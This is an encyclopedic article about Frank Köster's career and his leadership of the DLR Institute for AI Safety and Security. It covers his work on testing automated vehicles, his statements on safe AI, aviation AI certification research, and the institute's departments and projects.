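# Leadership of the DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security under Frank Köster

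## Frank Köster's career and the founding of the institute

The Institute for AI Safety and Security is part of the German Aerospace Center (Deutsches Zentrum für Luft- und Raumfahrt, DLR) and has sites in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and in Ulm. Its researchers develop methods for making artificial intelligence dependable enough for vehicles, aircraft, energy supply and industry. Frank Köster, a computer scientist who had spent the previous thirteen years at DLR working on automated driving, became its founding director in 2020. As of early December 2026, the institute's website lists Michael Felderer as acting director. DLR is a research centre, the German space agency and a project management agency, and it belongs to the Helmholtz Association of German research centres. Knake-Langhorst (2022) reported in *Verkehrssicherheit durch Digitalisierung* that DLR had more than 9,000 staff in 55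 institutes and facilities, working on aeronautics, space, energy, transport, security and digitalisation.

The institute's German name is Institut für KI-Sicherheit, and *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. Safety means that a system operates reliably and without error, so that it does no harm by malfunctioning. Security means that the system and its data are protected against attack or misuse from outside. For example, a car's camera system has a safety problem if it overlooks a cyclist in low sun, and a security problem if it misreads a road sign because somebody has stuck tape on it. When DLR (2020) announced the plan, it called the institute the "Institute of Artificial Intelligence Security", and the English name included both words only later. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* now presents treating the two together as the institute's unique selling point.

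The institute can also be confused by name with the federal government's AI safety institute. On 31 August 2026, Rhein-Zeitung reported the government institute's launch in Berlin in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The government institute evaluates the most advanced AI models for the government. It initially draws on staff and capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

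### Oldenburg, 1989–2007

Köster studied computer science at the University of Oldenburg from 1989 to 1996 and then worked until 2001 as a researcher at OFFIS, a computer science institute in the same city. The dates come from the CV in *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security* (Schab, 2026), published for the University of Bochum, where Köster has held a chair since 2025.

Köster's 2001 doctorate dealt with analysing simulations by "knowledge discovery in databases", an older name for data mining. A simulation that models many individuals separately produces far more output than anyone can read, and its behaviour arises from interactions that no programmer specified directly. Data mining searches large collections of records for regularities, so it can suggest why a simulation behaved as it did. *Techniken des Knowledge Discovery in Databases zur Analyse von Simulationen*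 (Köster, 2000) takes its example from environmental epidemiology, where models of individual people help researchers form hypotheses about how surroundings affect health. The engineering-software company PROSTEP's short biography of Köster, published with a 2022 interview, describes the doctorate as work on explaining simulation models with data mining and artificial intelligence. This use of AI to explain simulations differs from what researchers now call explainable AI, which tries to explain AI systems themselves.

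Köster stayed at the university as a research assistant until 2007, when he completed his habilitation, the qualification that traditionally leads to a German professorship. His habilitation thesis covered data-driven ways to judge from people's recorded behaviour whether they have mastered something, with examples from self-organised e-learning. Neither of his theses was about cars, but both dealt with how to reach a defensible judgement about a system or person from a large amount of recorded behaviour. An engineer who has to approve a self-driving vehicle faces a similar problem.

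### The Institute of Transportation Systems, 2007–2020

In 2007 Köster moved to DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems in Braunschweig, where he first led the group for concepts and technologies for assistance and automation systems, until 2011. Assistance systems support a driver who remains in charge, while automated systems take over some or all of the driving. Under partial automation, the driver still has to watch the traffic and be ready to step in. Köster told PROSTEP years later that checking whether a vehicle is working properly is "much more cognitively demanding" than driving it. A group developing such systems therefore has to design how the driver and the machine share the work, as well as the machine itself, which helps explain why psychologists worked with engineers in Braunschweig.

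In 2008 and 2009 Köster also led the group for simulation and simulators. A simulation computes how vehicles and traffic behave, and a simulator lets a person drive in it using a real seat and steering wheel. Researchers need both because they cannot responsibly test on a public road how a distracted driver responds when the automation disengages.

According to his CV, Köster headed the automotive department from 2009 to 2015. *Hands off the Steering Wheel* (2016), a portrait in the University of Oldenburg's magazine *Einblicke*, still describes him as its head and puts the team at more than 60 engineers, psychologists and computer scientists. Among other things, they tested emergency systems that combine braking with swerving. Such a system needs an accurate picture of everything around the car, because it has to work out within moments whether there is enough distance to stop and, if not,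 whether there is free space to steer into.

The Application Platform for Intelligent Mobility (AIM), which turned the city of Braunschweig into a research facility, was also built during the department's years. Köster's slides of November 2017, *Test of Automated and Connected Vehicles*, list its parts as databases, models and simulators, test tracks, a research intersection, a research level crossing and ordinary city streets. AIM's simulations ran at four levels of detail, from macroscopic models, which treat traffic as a flow, to sub-microscopic models, which represent processes inside a single vehicle. The levels exchanged parameters so that researchers could refine coarse results or aggregate detailed ones.

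Alongside his DLR posts, Köster was a professor at Oldenburg from 2014 to 2025 and headed the department of intelligent transportation systems. The University of Oldenburg's *Intelligent transport systems* lists the department's subjects as design processes and tools, software architectures for assistance and automation, platforms for standards-compliant development, and testing. Köster told Einblicke that the Oldenburg work was basic research and the Braunschweig work was closer to application. One problem at Oldenburg was how to combine embedded systems, the small computers that run features such as airbags and cruise control, into a whole.

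That problem also arose in his work at DLR from 2015 to 2017, when he headed the technology areas for system architectures and for verification and validation. Engineers verify that a system meets its specification, then validate that a system meeting it does what people need in the real world. A system's architecture affects both tasks, because separate components can be tested one by one, but components that share data and decisions can fail in combination.

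In the same two years he ran business development for the automotive field, and from 2017 to 2020 his brief extended to rail, public transport and intermodal mobility (journeys that combine several means of transport), and traffic management. A good part of the job was technical, because test infrastructure for automated driving is too expensive for most single users, so somebody has to design it for many and bring them together. Köster was responsible for the activities of the Test Field Lower Saxony, 280 kilometres of motorways, highways and other roads that extended AIM beyond the city. In a March 2017 talk, *Testfeld Niedersachsen*, he put construction funding at 2.5 million euros each from the state of Lower Saxony and DLR, with partners paying for operation according to use.

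### Testing an automated driving function

Köster told Einblicke that reliable results from the road alone would take well over 200 million test kilometres. A textbook rule of statistics shows why such figures are so large. If a fleet drives *n* kilometres without a serious accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its accident rate is below about 3/*n* per kilometre. After 200 million kilometres without a serious accident, the upper limit is still about one per 67 million kilometres. Any substantial change to the software means the rate has to be established again, because those kilometres were driven with the old version.

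In the PEGASUS project, which ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs, 17 partners from research and industry looked for a substitute. Köster took part from the start, as co-author of Mazzega, Köster and Lemmer (2016), *Testing of Highly Automated Driving Functions*, and of a conference paper from the same year with a German title about how well automated vehicles have to drive. PEGASUS dealt with level 3 motorway functions, which drive the car by themselves but may call the driver back. The partners wanted testing criteria and procedures that the whole industry would accept, and they wanted tests to begin early in development, when changes are cheap.

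The clearest example of how simulation can take over part of the work is a paper Köster wrote with three colleagues, *Simulation-Based Identification of Critical Scenarios for Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (Hallerbach, Xia et al., 2018). They couple several simulations. One computes the vehicle's motion and contains a digital prototype of the vehicle. A traffic simulation supplies the surrounding cars and their human drivers' behaviour, and another simulation adds the cooperative features of networked vehicles. The researchers run the coupled system and score the resulting situations with metrics to pick out the critical ones.

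Some of these metrics measure safety in the usual sense. The best-known such measure in traffic research is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes. A car at 130 km/h that is 50 metres behind a lorry at 80 km/h closes the gap at about 14 metres per second, which leaves 3.6 seconds. Hallerbach and colleagues added new metrics for the quality of traffic. These matter because an automated car that never collides with anything may still brake so hesitantly that it disrupts the traffic behind it.

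The critical scenarios then move to test benches and proving grounds, where real components replace simulated ones and conditions are closer to those on the road. Expensive physical tests are thus used for situations that already looked dangerous in simulation. Hallerbach (2020), in *Simulation-based testing of cooperative and automated vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Oldenburg, develops the same toolchain and stresses that it works even early in development. As the vehicle matures, the digital prototype becomes a "digital twin", a model that matches the real car.

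The traffic model is the weak point because a simulation cannot reveal a dangerous situation that its simulated drivers never produce, and real drivers sometimes behave oddly. Dobriloff's *An all-purpose test field* describes a test field with 71 masts, each eight metres tall, along 7.5 kilometres of the A39 motorway near Braunschweig. Stereo cameras on the masts record traffic anonymously around the clock and capture each vehicle's continuous path through the entire section. Researchers can use this data to check their models and derive test scenarios, including ones in which people break the rules. They can also replay part of the course on a computer, using a virtual counterpart of about 84 kilometres built on high-precision maps.

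The inauguration took place on 8 January 2020. Köster told Dobriloff that testing automated vehicles requires simulation together with mixed reality (for instance a real car reacting to simulated traffic), closed test sites and public roads. His slides of November 2017 list the validity of the various test methods, and the limits within which each applies, as a subject for further work. *PEGASUS Project Family Perspective* (Fischer, Köster and Mosebach, 2023) presents a general simulation architecture and approaches to safety argumentation from two successor projects, SET Level and VVM, but still reports open issues. A simulation that finds dangerous scenarios is useful to a developer well before anyone has settled how much weight a licensing authority should give its results.

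### From the Senate decision to the opening

The DLR Senate decided on 3 December 2020 to set up the new institute, subject to a ruling by the federal parliament. Köster became its director that month, according to PROSTEP. DLR's reasons for founding the institute had also come up in PEGASUS. Anke Kaysser-Pyzalla, chair of DLR's executive board, said that introducing AI into aeronautics and transport would largely depend on reliable proof that it has the required level of security. The institute was to combine existing work at DLR and develop methods for aeronautics, space, energy and transport, with attention to ethical, legal and social issues.

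No announcement from the founding explains why DLR chose Köster. His record fits the safety part of the task, since he had spent a decade working on how to show that a complex system works, but it includes less on security. Cybersecurity and data protection appear in his 2017 slides as fields of action in federal transport policy, alongside the testing methods he specialized in.

The institute officially opened on 22 November 2022, nearly two years after the decision. According to a DLR (2022) photo caption, Köster and Klaus Hamacher, deputy chair of the executive board, unveiled a stele in Sankt Augustin, while other guests, including a member of the federal parliament, joined online. DLR's *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022) described a division of work across the sites that followed the two meanings of *Sicherheit*, safety and security.

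The Ulm site was to work on safety. Its researchers were to develop methods for testing and evaluating AI, such as the perception systems of automated cars, and to study how people work with machines that continue to learn. They were also to research quantum computers as a basis for machine learning. Security was assigned to Sankt Augustin, with an emphasis on giving certain users access to sensitive data for certain purposes while protecting personal information. In a demonstration at the opening, a vehicle collected data as it drove and algorithms evaluated the data on board, an approach called compute-to-data. Köster spoke at the opening of "safety and security by design", the principle of building in both properties from the first step.

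Transport remained a prominent part of the institute's work. When it opened, the institute coordinated GAIA-X 4 Future Mobility, a family of projects on data exchange with more than 80 participants. A DLR slide in Knake-Langhorst (2023), *Zukunft der Mobilität*, lists it among the institutes of the transport programme, alongside the one Köster had come from. The 2022 plans were for up to 75 employees in Ulm and 45 in Sankt Augustin, about 120 in total. DLR's current description of the institute gives no staff number, so it is unclear how much of that growth took place.

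## Köster's public statements on safe and trustworthy AI

Köster's quoted statements on AI safety are mostly short and come from DLR announcements, an interview with an engineering firm and a university news page. Nearly all concern AI in machines such as cars, aircraft and robots. Research papers he co-authored cover the same ideas in more detail, especially for aviation, where safety-critical systems must be certified before they fly.

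### Safety and security by design

At the institute's opening in November 2022, Köster called safety and security by design "a defining concept when developing algorithms", according to DLR. He said both properties had to be "an essential component from the very beginning" and at every later stage. He considered the principle indispensable for DLR because its research mostly serves demanding applications.

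In the conference poster *Safety-by-Design for Deep Learning Methods at the Example of Autonomous Driving*, Kees, Köster and Hallerbach (2024) define the safety half of the principle as considering safety early, in the design and concept phase. They contrast this with engineers' common habit of concentrating on what stakeholders have asked for and giving safety lower priority. By their definition, a safe system still has risks, but its developers have assessed them and planned how to deal with them.

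For example, if the developers of a car that has to detect pedestrians at night consider darkness in the concept phase, they can choose a thermal camera, leave space for it in the bodywork and collect night-time images for training. If they only discover the problem in the finished car, they may have to limit its speed after dark.

The main difficulty is the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A car that brakes for every shadow that might be an obstacle will rarely hit anyone, but few people will want to ride in it. Kees and colleagues set out to model this trade-off for deep learning, where the balance is especially hard to strike because engineers cannot tell from inspecting a neural network when it will fail.

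### The whole life cycle

On 7 November 2023, a week after the first AI Safety Summit in England, DLR published Köster's comments on the meeting. He saw the biggest challenge in the fact that building safety and security into "a single component of a system" is not enough. Engineers had to consider "the entire life cycle of an AI and how it is embedded", he said in DLR's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The life cycle runs from collecting training data through validation and use to later updates. The embedding is everything around the AI, such as sensors, other software and the people who act on its output. DLR's text includes managing training and validation data and supplying data during operation.

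One application in that text is condition-based maintenance, in which a workshop replaces parts based on their measured condition instead of at fixed intervals. Suppose a model estimates the wear of a wheel bearing from its vibrations. If the training data come only from new vehicles, they contain no examples of advanced wear, and validation on the same vehicles will not reveal the gap. If a supplier later fits a more sensitive vibration sensor, the readings shift, and the unchanged model may report wear in healthy bearings. Even a correct warning does not prevent the bearing from failing if nobody reads it.

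In practice no single company sees this whole chain. The supplier knows the sensor, the carmaker knows the vehicle and the workshop knows what it repaired. Köster's institute worked on this problem in GAIA-X 4 Future Mobility and in Catena-X, the car industry's data-sharing project. Both projects aim to create decentralised networks in which organisations share data and digital services under agreed rules. According to DLR, the research dealt with where data comes from and how to protect personal and sensitive data. Tracing data can conflict with protecting it, since a complete record of where vehicle data came from may also show who drove where.

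### Repeated improvement and the proof of safety

In an undated interview with the engineering firm IAV about the project AI in the Loop, Köster said that developers can no longer design, implement and roll out AI-based products "in one step". Instead, he said, they combine development and operation, an approach known as DevOps, and keep improving the product while customers use it. The visible part of the project was a set of service robots that already drove around DLR, collected guests from the lift and made their way through crowds. Köster said the robots mainly served to make the work understandable, and that DLR wanted general solutions for robotics, aviation and cars.

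This way of working requires what he called "safety-oriented proofs for an iterated system development". In engineering, a safety proof is usually a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a particular version of a system meets stated requirements under stated operating conditions.

Suppose the first version of a robot's image recognition gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right. Its developers then retrain the neural network with new images from the corridors. Training changes the weights, the numbers the network uses to compute its output. Because the same weights are used for many different images, better results on the new images can come with worse results on some old ones. If the second version gets 9,950 test images right, it makes half as many mistakes, but all 50 could be on images that the first version recognised. If those 50 images show people lying on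 the floor, the update has made the robot more dangerous even though it makes fewer mistakes overall. Köster mentioned a person on the floor, who might have a health problem, as something a robot should be able to recognise.

The developers can catch such errors by repeating the old tests, but only in situations the tests cover. In conventional software, they can often trace which functions depend on the altered code and concentrate on those, but they cannot narrow the tests this way for a retrained network. The surroundings may also change, because visitors who have got used to the robots walk closer to them than in the first week. Requirements, test cases and testing tools carry over to the next version, but the developers have to establish the result again, and if that takes months, they cannot release an improvement every week.

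### A pattern on a T-shirt

In the same interview, Köster gave "a special pattern on a T-shirt" as an example of an attack that stops a camera system from recognising objects correctly. Such a shirt can also cause this problem when nobody intends it to.

In the safety version of the problem, a visitor happens to wear a shirt whose print confuses the network, and the robot does not slow down. Engineers need to know how often this happens. They can photograph people in ordinary clothes, estimate the failure rate and add the prints that confuse the network to the training data. If one visitor in 100,000 wears such a shirt and a robot meets 100 visitors a day, it will meet one wearing such a shirt about every 1,000 days.

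That figure is useless against an attacker, who wears the shirt on purpose, as often as he likes, and can design it to avoid detection. He tries patterns on a copy of the network, or on a similar one, and keeps every small change that makes the network less likely to detect a person. Retraining the network on his pattern may defeat it, but he can then search for another. So the engineers have to work out what an attacker with a given amount of knowledge and effort could achieve.

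Köster proposed finding out how far such deception can go and how "other sensors or data sources" can compensate for it. A laser scanner, for instance, measures distances and shapes, which a printed pattern hardly affects, so the robot can stop for an obstacle that its camera has not recognised as a person. If the camera and the scanner each miss one person in 100 and their failures are independent, together they miss only one person in 10,000.

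However, failures are often not independent. Thick smoke can impair both sensors at once, and an attacker who knows about the scanner will look for a disguise that fools both. The robot also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it stops whenever either one reports an obstacle, a reflection may be enough to halt it. An outside data source, such as a camera in the building, helps only if it is trustworthy, and it gives an attacker one more thing to tamper with.

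### A process for certifying AI in aircraft

Repeated improvement is hardest to reconcile with safety proofs in aviation. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2025) proposes a development process for reconciling the two. Köster is one of its ten authors, credited with supervision but not with the concept or the writing. The paper is therefore better evidence of the institute's direction under him than of his personal views.

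Aircraft developers normally follow the V-model, working down from the requirements for the whole system to its components, then back up through a test for each level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted this into a W-shaped process, which adds steps for managing training data, training a model and verifying both the training and the finished model. The underlying idea, which EASA calls learning assurance, covers all the actions that give sufficient confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

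Christensen and colleagues extend the W at both ends. At the beginning, everyone concerned agrees on what the system is for and how people will use it. From this description, the developers derive the operating conditions of the whole system and then those of its AI component, and they match each definition with a test. At the end, Christensen and colleagues add four steps from DevOps: release, deploy, operate and monitor. Monitoring checks, among other things, whether the aircraft is still within the defined conditions, and sends data back to the developers for the next round. They recommend keeping the network "frozen" in operation so that it does not keep learning in flight.

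The speed of the cycle depends on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation authorities grade systems from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. A system that recommends films to passengers is at level E and needs no certification, so an airline could update it over the air. The paper's main example is ACAS X, a new generation of collision avoidance that advises pilots how to evade another aircraft. The authors put it at level B, where every new version needs extensive certification. They suggest two cycles for such systems. In the fast cycle, the developers improve the system among themselves, for instance in a flight simulator. Only a mature version enters the slow cycle and goes to the authority. This reduces the number of versions that need a proof, although a proof for one version is still not valid for the next.

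The paper reports no test of the process. In the published peer review, a reviewer called the example theoretical and asked for pilot studies. Christensen and colleagues replied that they had none yet but were working on a follow-up that would apply the approach to a real-world problem. The process also does not suit unsupervised or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns without labelled examples. The paper does not settle how to fit the operations phase into existing certification, how much feedback that phase must supply or how to transfer the data safely from the aircraft to the developers.

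Researchers at the institute have since tried out parts of the approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026), which Köster again co-authored, deals with a system's operating conditions. EASA requires developers to define these but does not tell them how. The conditions determine which data the developers need. If a system has to work at a certain range of altitudes, for example, the training data must cover that range. Werner and colleagues developed a tabular notation and a sequence of steps and applied them to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. They state that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and is not enough for a complete safety case.

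### Can anyone meet the requirements?

Some researchers doubt that learning systems can satisfy EASA's requirements. In *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* (2024), De Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues examined whether developers can meet them even in a relatively simple regression task, in which a model predicts a number. Christensen and colleagues summarize the criticism by saying that the general process is beyond dispute, but that developers can verify some objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

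Generalisation, a network's performance on inputs that were not in its training data, illustrates the problem. EASA wants developers to quantify how much worse a network can perform on such inputs than on its training data. According to a textbook result, if training selects one of *N* possible networks using *n* independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by no more than √((ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*). A modest network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With a million training examples, the formula gives about 3.3, or 330 percentage points, which is useless as a limit because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. A separate test set gives a much tighter limit, but only for situations like those in the test. Demonstrating a very low failure rate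 also takes an enormous number of test situations, as with the test kilometres in Köster's earlier work on cars.

Köster and four colleagues have a good reply for one type of system in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), which again uses collision avoidance as its example. ACAS X takes its advice from a precomputed table so large that even a reduced version needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. A neural network can replace the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore run the network on every entry, compare its answers with the table, and store the inputs it gets wrong in a smaller table with the correct advice. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. De Grancey was also among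 the researchers who introduced this "safety net" in 2021.

The 2026 study used two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The first has 40 networks with 53,792 possible inputs each, about 2.2 million in total, and the second has nine networks with just over 4 million each. On average, the networks alone were right for 99.65 per cent of inputs in the turning system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one. With their safety nets, both systems matched the original tables on every input and took up 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes respectively. The researchers don't have to estimate how well the networks generalise, because they have checked every input the system accepts. The method also makes updates easier, since a computer can run the same complete check on each new network.

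The guarantee applies only to the grid of values in the table. The system rounds real positions, which fall between these values, to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion states for each of its parts, and present their results as a demonstration of the method. They followed the extended W-shaped process through training and verification but did not operate the system on an aircraft.

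A safety net also needs a correct answer for every possible input, and no table of such answers exists for street scenes or for people in patterned shirts. The reply therefore works for compressing a known table, but the objection still applies to the camera systems in most of Köster's examples. According to DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*, the Safe AI Engineering project, which Köster coordinates with Ulrich Wurstbauer of DXC Luxoft, aims to produce a standard for safeguarding AI in vehicles.

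### National rules and shared findings

EASA and its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration, have each published their own initial guidance on AI in aircraft. Köster's comments on the 2023 summit suggest that he would see some value in such differences. Representatives of almost 30 countries and of technology companies attended the summit, and a joint declaration promised cooperation. Köster welcomed the declaration for linking the risks of AI with their possible effects on society. He said that understanding the risks was "the only way to make rational decisions on the use or regulation of AI".

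He also approved of the declaration's acceptance that countries may manage AI safety differently, according to their circumstances and laws. He said that the use of AI was only beginning and that with different approaches "societies can learn more quickly how to deal with AI", provided that they share their findings "from the outset". For example, one aviation authority might admit low-risk AI functions early and gain operating experience, while another waits for a complete standard and has more thorough requirements, but neither can learn from the other if they keep their failures secret.

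Companies often have commercial reasons to keep failures to themselves, and Köster does not explain in his published comments who would make companies report them. Different rules also cost money, because a manufacturer that sells in several markets has to satisfy each authority. Engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the US company Collins Aerospace looked for a shared approach in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). Countries can learn from each other's mistakes only if the damage stays limited and local. This is more plausible for an aircraft component, because an authority can ground the aircraft, than for a model that people worldwide can use on the day of its release.

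The summit dealt mainly with models of that second kind, the most capable general-purpose systems. Köster's comments on it covered automated driving and flying, robotics, and the processing of sensitive personal or company data, but did not mention those models. The research interests Schab listed for him in February 2026 again centred on safety-critical systems and included safety "by design", support for the entire life cycle and successive improvement. His own quoted remark on that occasion was that safety and security topics "can be easily integrated into already established research activities" at the University of Bochum.

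A search found no public statements by Köster on general-purpose AI models. He may have made some, since many of his talks are not available in writing. DLR's online publication list, *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, marks several talks from 2023 as unpublished, including one on Gaia-X at a G7 meeting in Takasaki, Japan. The closest match in the list is a 2025 conference paper by eight authors, including Köster, on large language models as an interface to conflict resolution in air traffic control. The institute's department page, *AI Engineering*, refers to the security of "both weak and strong AI", meaning AI for particular tasks and AI with general abilities like a human's, but does not attribute those words to Köster.

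## Departments, their heads and the change of director in 2026

The institute has four scientific departments and a fifth for strategy and technology transfer, all under the director. DLR's *About us* page lists all five as departments, while the institute's main page presents strategy as a supporting unit.

| Department | Head | Site of the head's office | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engineering | Sven Hallerbach | Ulm | Development processes and tests for AI in safety-critical systems; cooperation between people and AI |
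| Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions | Arne Raulf | Sankt Augustin | AI methods whose safety and security engineers can verify |
| Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures | Michael Karl | Sankt Augustin | Secure exchange and use of sensitive data |
| Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods | Hans-Martin Rieser | Ulm | Protecting the hardware and software on which AI runs; quantum computing |
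| Business Development & Strategy | Simon Odrowski | Sankt Augustin | Strategy, technology transfer, ethical, legal and social questions |

DLR named these heads on its department pages between December 2025 and April 2026, and still listed Hallerbach in early May. In December 2026, after the change of director, the institute's main page listed the same five units without naming their heads, so some heads may have changed since the spring. It is unclear whether any of the five had a predecessor. Hallerbach had previously worked with Köster on the 2018 paper about finding critical traffic scenarios.

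The 2022 plans put safety in Ulm and security in Sankt Augustin, but the department heads' addresses only partly match that division. Raulf's department in Sankt Augustin works on proving that algorithms are correct, which is largely a safety task, while Rieser's in Ulm works on protecting computers against attack, a security task. But the addresses only show where the heads have their offices, and their staff may work at either site.

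### What the departments work on

Hallerbach's department develops methods that let engineers build AI responsibly into critical systems. Its researchers also study how people can contribute while a machine is learning. DLR counts this approach, known as human-in-the-loop, among the department's main concerns. A warehouse worker might point out near misses that a robot's sensors did not detect. According to DLR's *Designing safe AI robotics for people, mobility and logistics*, the institute leads a project on safe cooperation between people and AI and runs the practical trials at its own research facility, RAPID.

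Raulf's department looks for AI methods with provable properties. According to DLR's *Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions*, researchers can either make an existing method verifiable or build a new one that meets the relevant standards from the outset. "Hybrid" refers to combining data with human experience, and neural networks with symbolic methods, which people can read. A rule such as "do not accelerate if the gap is shorter than the braking distance" is symbolic. If this rule can overrule a neural network, engineers can prove that the car obeys it whatever the network outputs. They still have to trust the measurement of the gap, and if another neural network measures it, they again have the problem of verifying a neural network.

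Karl's department deals with data that its owners do not want to hand over. One research question in DLR's *Safety-Critical Data Infrastructures* is how to process such data on somebody else's computers without revealing its content. A textbook technique for this is secret sharing. Suppose three carmakers want to know the total number of brake sensor failures across their fleets, but none will tell the others its own figure. A carmaker with 120 failures splits the figure into three random numbers that add up to it, such as 500, −700 and 320. It keeps one and sends one to each competitor, and the others do the same with their figures. Each company adds the three numbers it now holds and publishes only the sum. These sums add up to the total number of failures.

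Nobody can work out a company's figure from a single random number, but two carmakers working together can subtract their own failures from the total to find the third company's. The calculation also runs normally if somebody enters a false figure. The department therefore has good reason to work on measuring data quality and detecting manipulation as well as on keeping data secret.

Rieser's department studies the machines that run AI, from small devices in vehicles to high-performance computers. Even a well-tested model can give wrong answers if an attacker changes its weights in the device's memory. The researchers therefore consider the whole system that runs the model, according to DLR's *Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods*. They also investigate whether quantum computers are suitable for AI, how to make AI on them safe and comprehensible, and what new attacks such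 computers might enable.

Two doctoral projects with Ulm University deal with quantum tensor networks, according to DLR's *Cooperation with Ulm University*. A full description of *n* qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, generally takes 2 to the power of *n* numbers, which is more than a million billion for 50 qubits. A common type of tensor network uses fewer numbers by replacing this description with a chain of small tables, each linked to its neighbours. If each link can take up to *χ* values, the chain needs about 2*nχ*² numbers, or roughly 100,000 for 50 qubits and *χ* = 32. The reduction is smaller when distant parts of the chain depend strongly on each other, because *χ* must then be larger.

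In July 2025 Rieser and his colleague Lautaro Hickmann used a game on the institute's "Quantum Arcade Machine" to show Ronja Kemmer, a visiting member of the federal parliament, how quantum AI differs from classical AI. DLR's *Research meets politics* (2025) mentions faster learning and more computing power as potential benefits of quantum AI, but reports no practical application in which it has outperformed an ordinary computer.

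Odrowski's department follows developments in the field, keeps the institute's research plan up to date and maintains its contacts with industry. It also takes part in research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI, including a common approach to assessing the risks of AI and people's acceptance of it. DLR's *Business Development & Strategy* lists sociology, psychology, philosophy and law among the disciplines at the institute. The department also handles technology transfer and public relations. This could be awkward at times, since it both promotes the institute's technology and helps to assess the risks of such technology.

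### Safe AI Engineering

Hallerbach's department works with much of the German car industry on Safe AI Engineering, a project that began in March 2025. It is meant to give manufacturers an accepted way to show that an AI function in a vehicle is safe. According to DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025), the project has 24 partners, and DLR and DXC Luxoft, an IT services company, jointly manage it. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* gives February 2028 as the project's end date. The total budget is 34.5 million euros, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy is providing 17.2 million.

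The participants include Mercedes-Benz, Porsche and Opel, large suppliers such as Bosch and ZF, and several universities and research institutes. DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* also lists the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute and TÜV AI.Lab, which develops tests for AI. Their involvement matters because a method that only manufacturers accept would be of little use when an authority has to approve a car.

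The partners test their methods on an AI function that recognises pedestrians. They work through three use cases, which progress from static scenes to complex moving traffic, and draw on three international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a broken cable. SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a detector fails to detect a person in a dark coat. ISO/PAS 8800 is specific to AI in road vehicles.

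Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute for safe software systems, co-leads the work on the formal safety argument. Its researchers write safety requirements as "design contracts", which state what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If the system needs half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car travels about 7 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking. The contract for the detector could therefore require it to recognise a pedestrian from at least 19 metres away, assuming a dry road. The engineers can test the detector against this distance without testing the whole car each time. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 26 metres to stop, so a detector that only just fulfils the contract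 is no longer good enough, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

The DLR institute helps run the project and develop the overall method, and also works on making data reusable. Companies collect expensive training images with one vehicle and want to reuse them for the next, but the cameras differ. A pedestrian 1.8 metres tall and 30 metres away is 60 pixels high in images from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 120 pixels high if the focal length is 2,000 pixels. A network trained on images from one camera may therefore misinterpret images from the other. Researchers can rescale the images to a common size, but this does not restore details that the weaker camera never recorded, so they also have to assess how much useful information remains.

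The institute's tasks also include monitoring the confidence that the AI assigns to its results. If a detector reports a pedestrian with 90 per cent confidence, it should be right in nine out of ten such cases. If it is right in only seven out of ten when it rains, a car that relies on the stated confidence will take too many risks. Checking this on the road is difficult because the car has no independent record of what the object really was. One possibility is to compare an early detection with a later one, made when the car is closer and its sensors capture the object more clearly.

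The institute uses these uncertainty estimates to assess risk, taking into account the possible harm as well as the probability. For example, a 5 per cent chance that an object on the road is a child is reason enough to brake, but the same chance that it is a cardboard box may not be.

Raulf's department also covers explaining AI decisions, and Karl's covers data quality. But DLR places the institute's work on the project in AI Engineering, so the departments' subjects overlap more than their names suggest.

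### The chair in Bochum

Köster was coordinating Safe AI Engineering for DLR when he moved from Oldenburg to Ruhr University Bochum, where he became Professor of AI Safety and Security in December 2025. The research interests that Schab listed for him there largely match the topics of the institute's departments, including AI engineering, algorithms, decentralised data networks and ethical questions, and omit only quantum computing.

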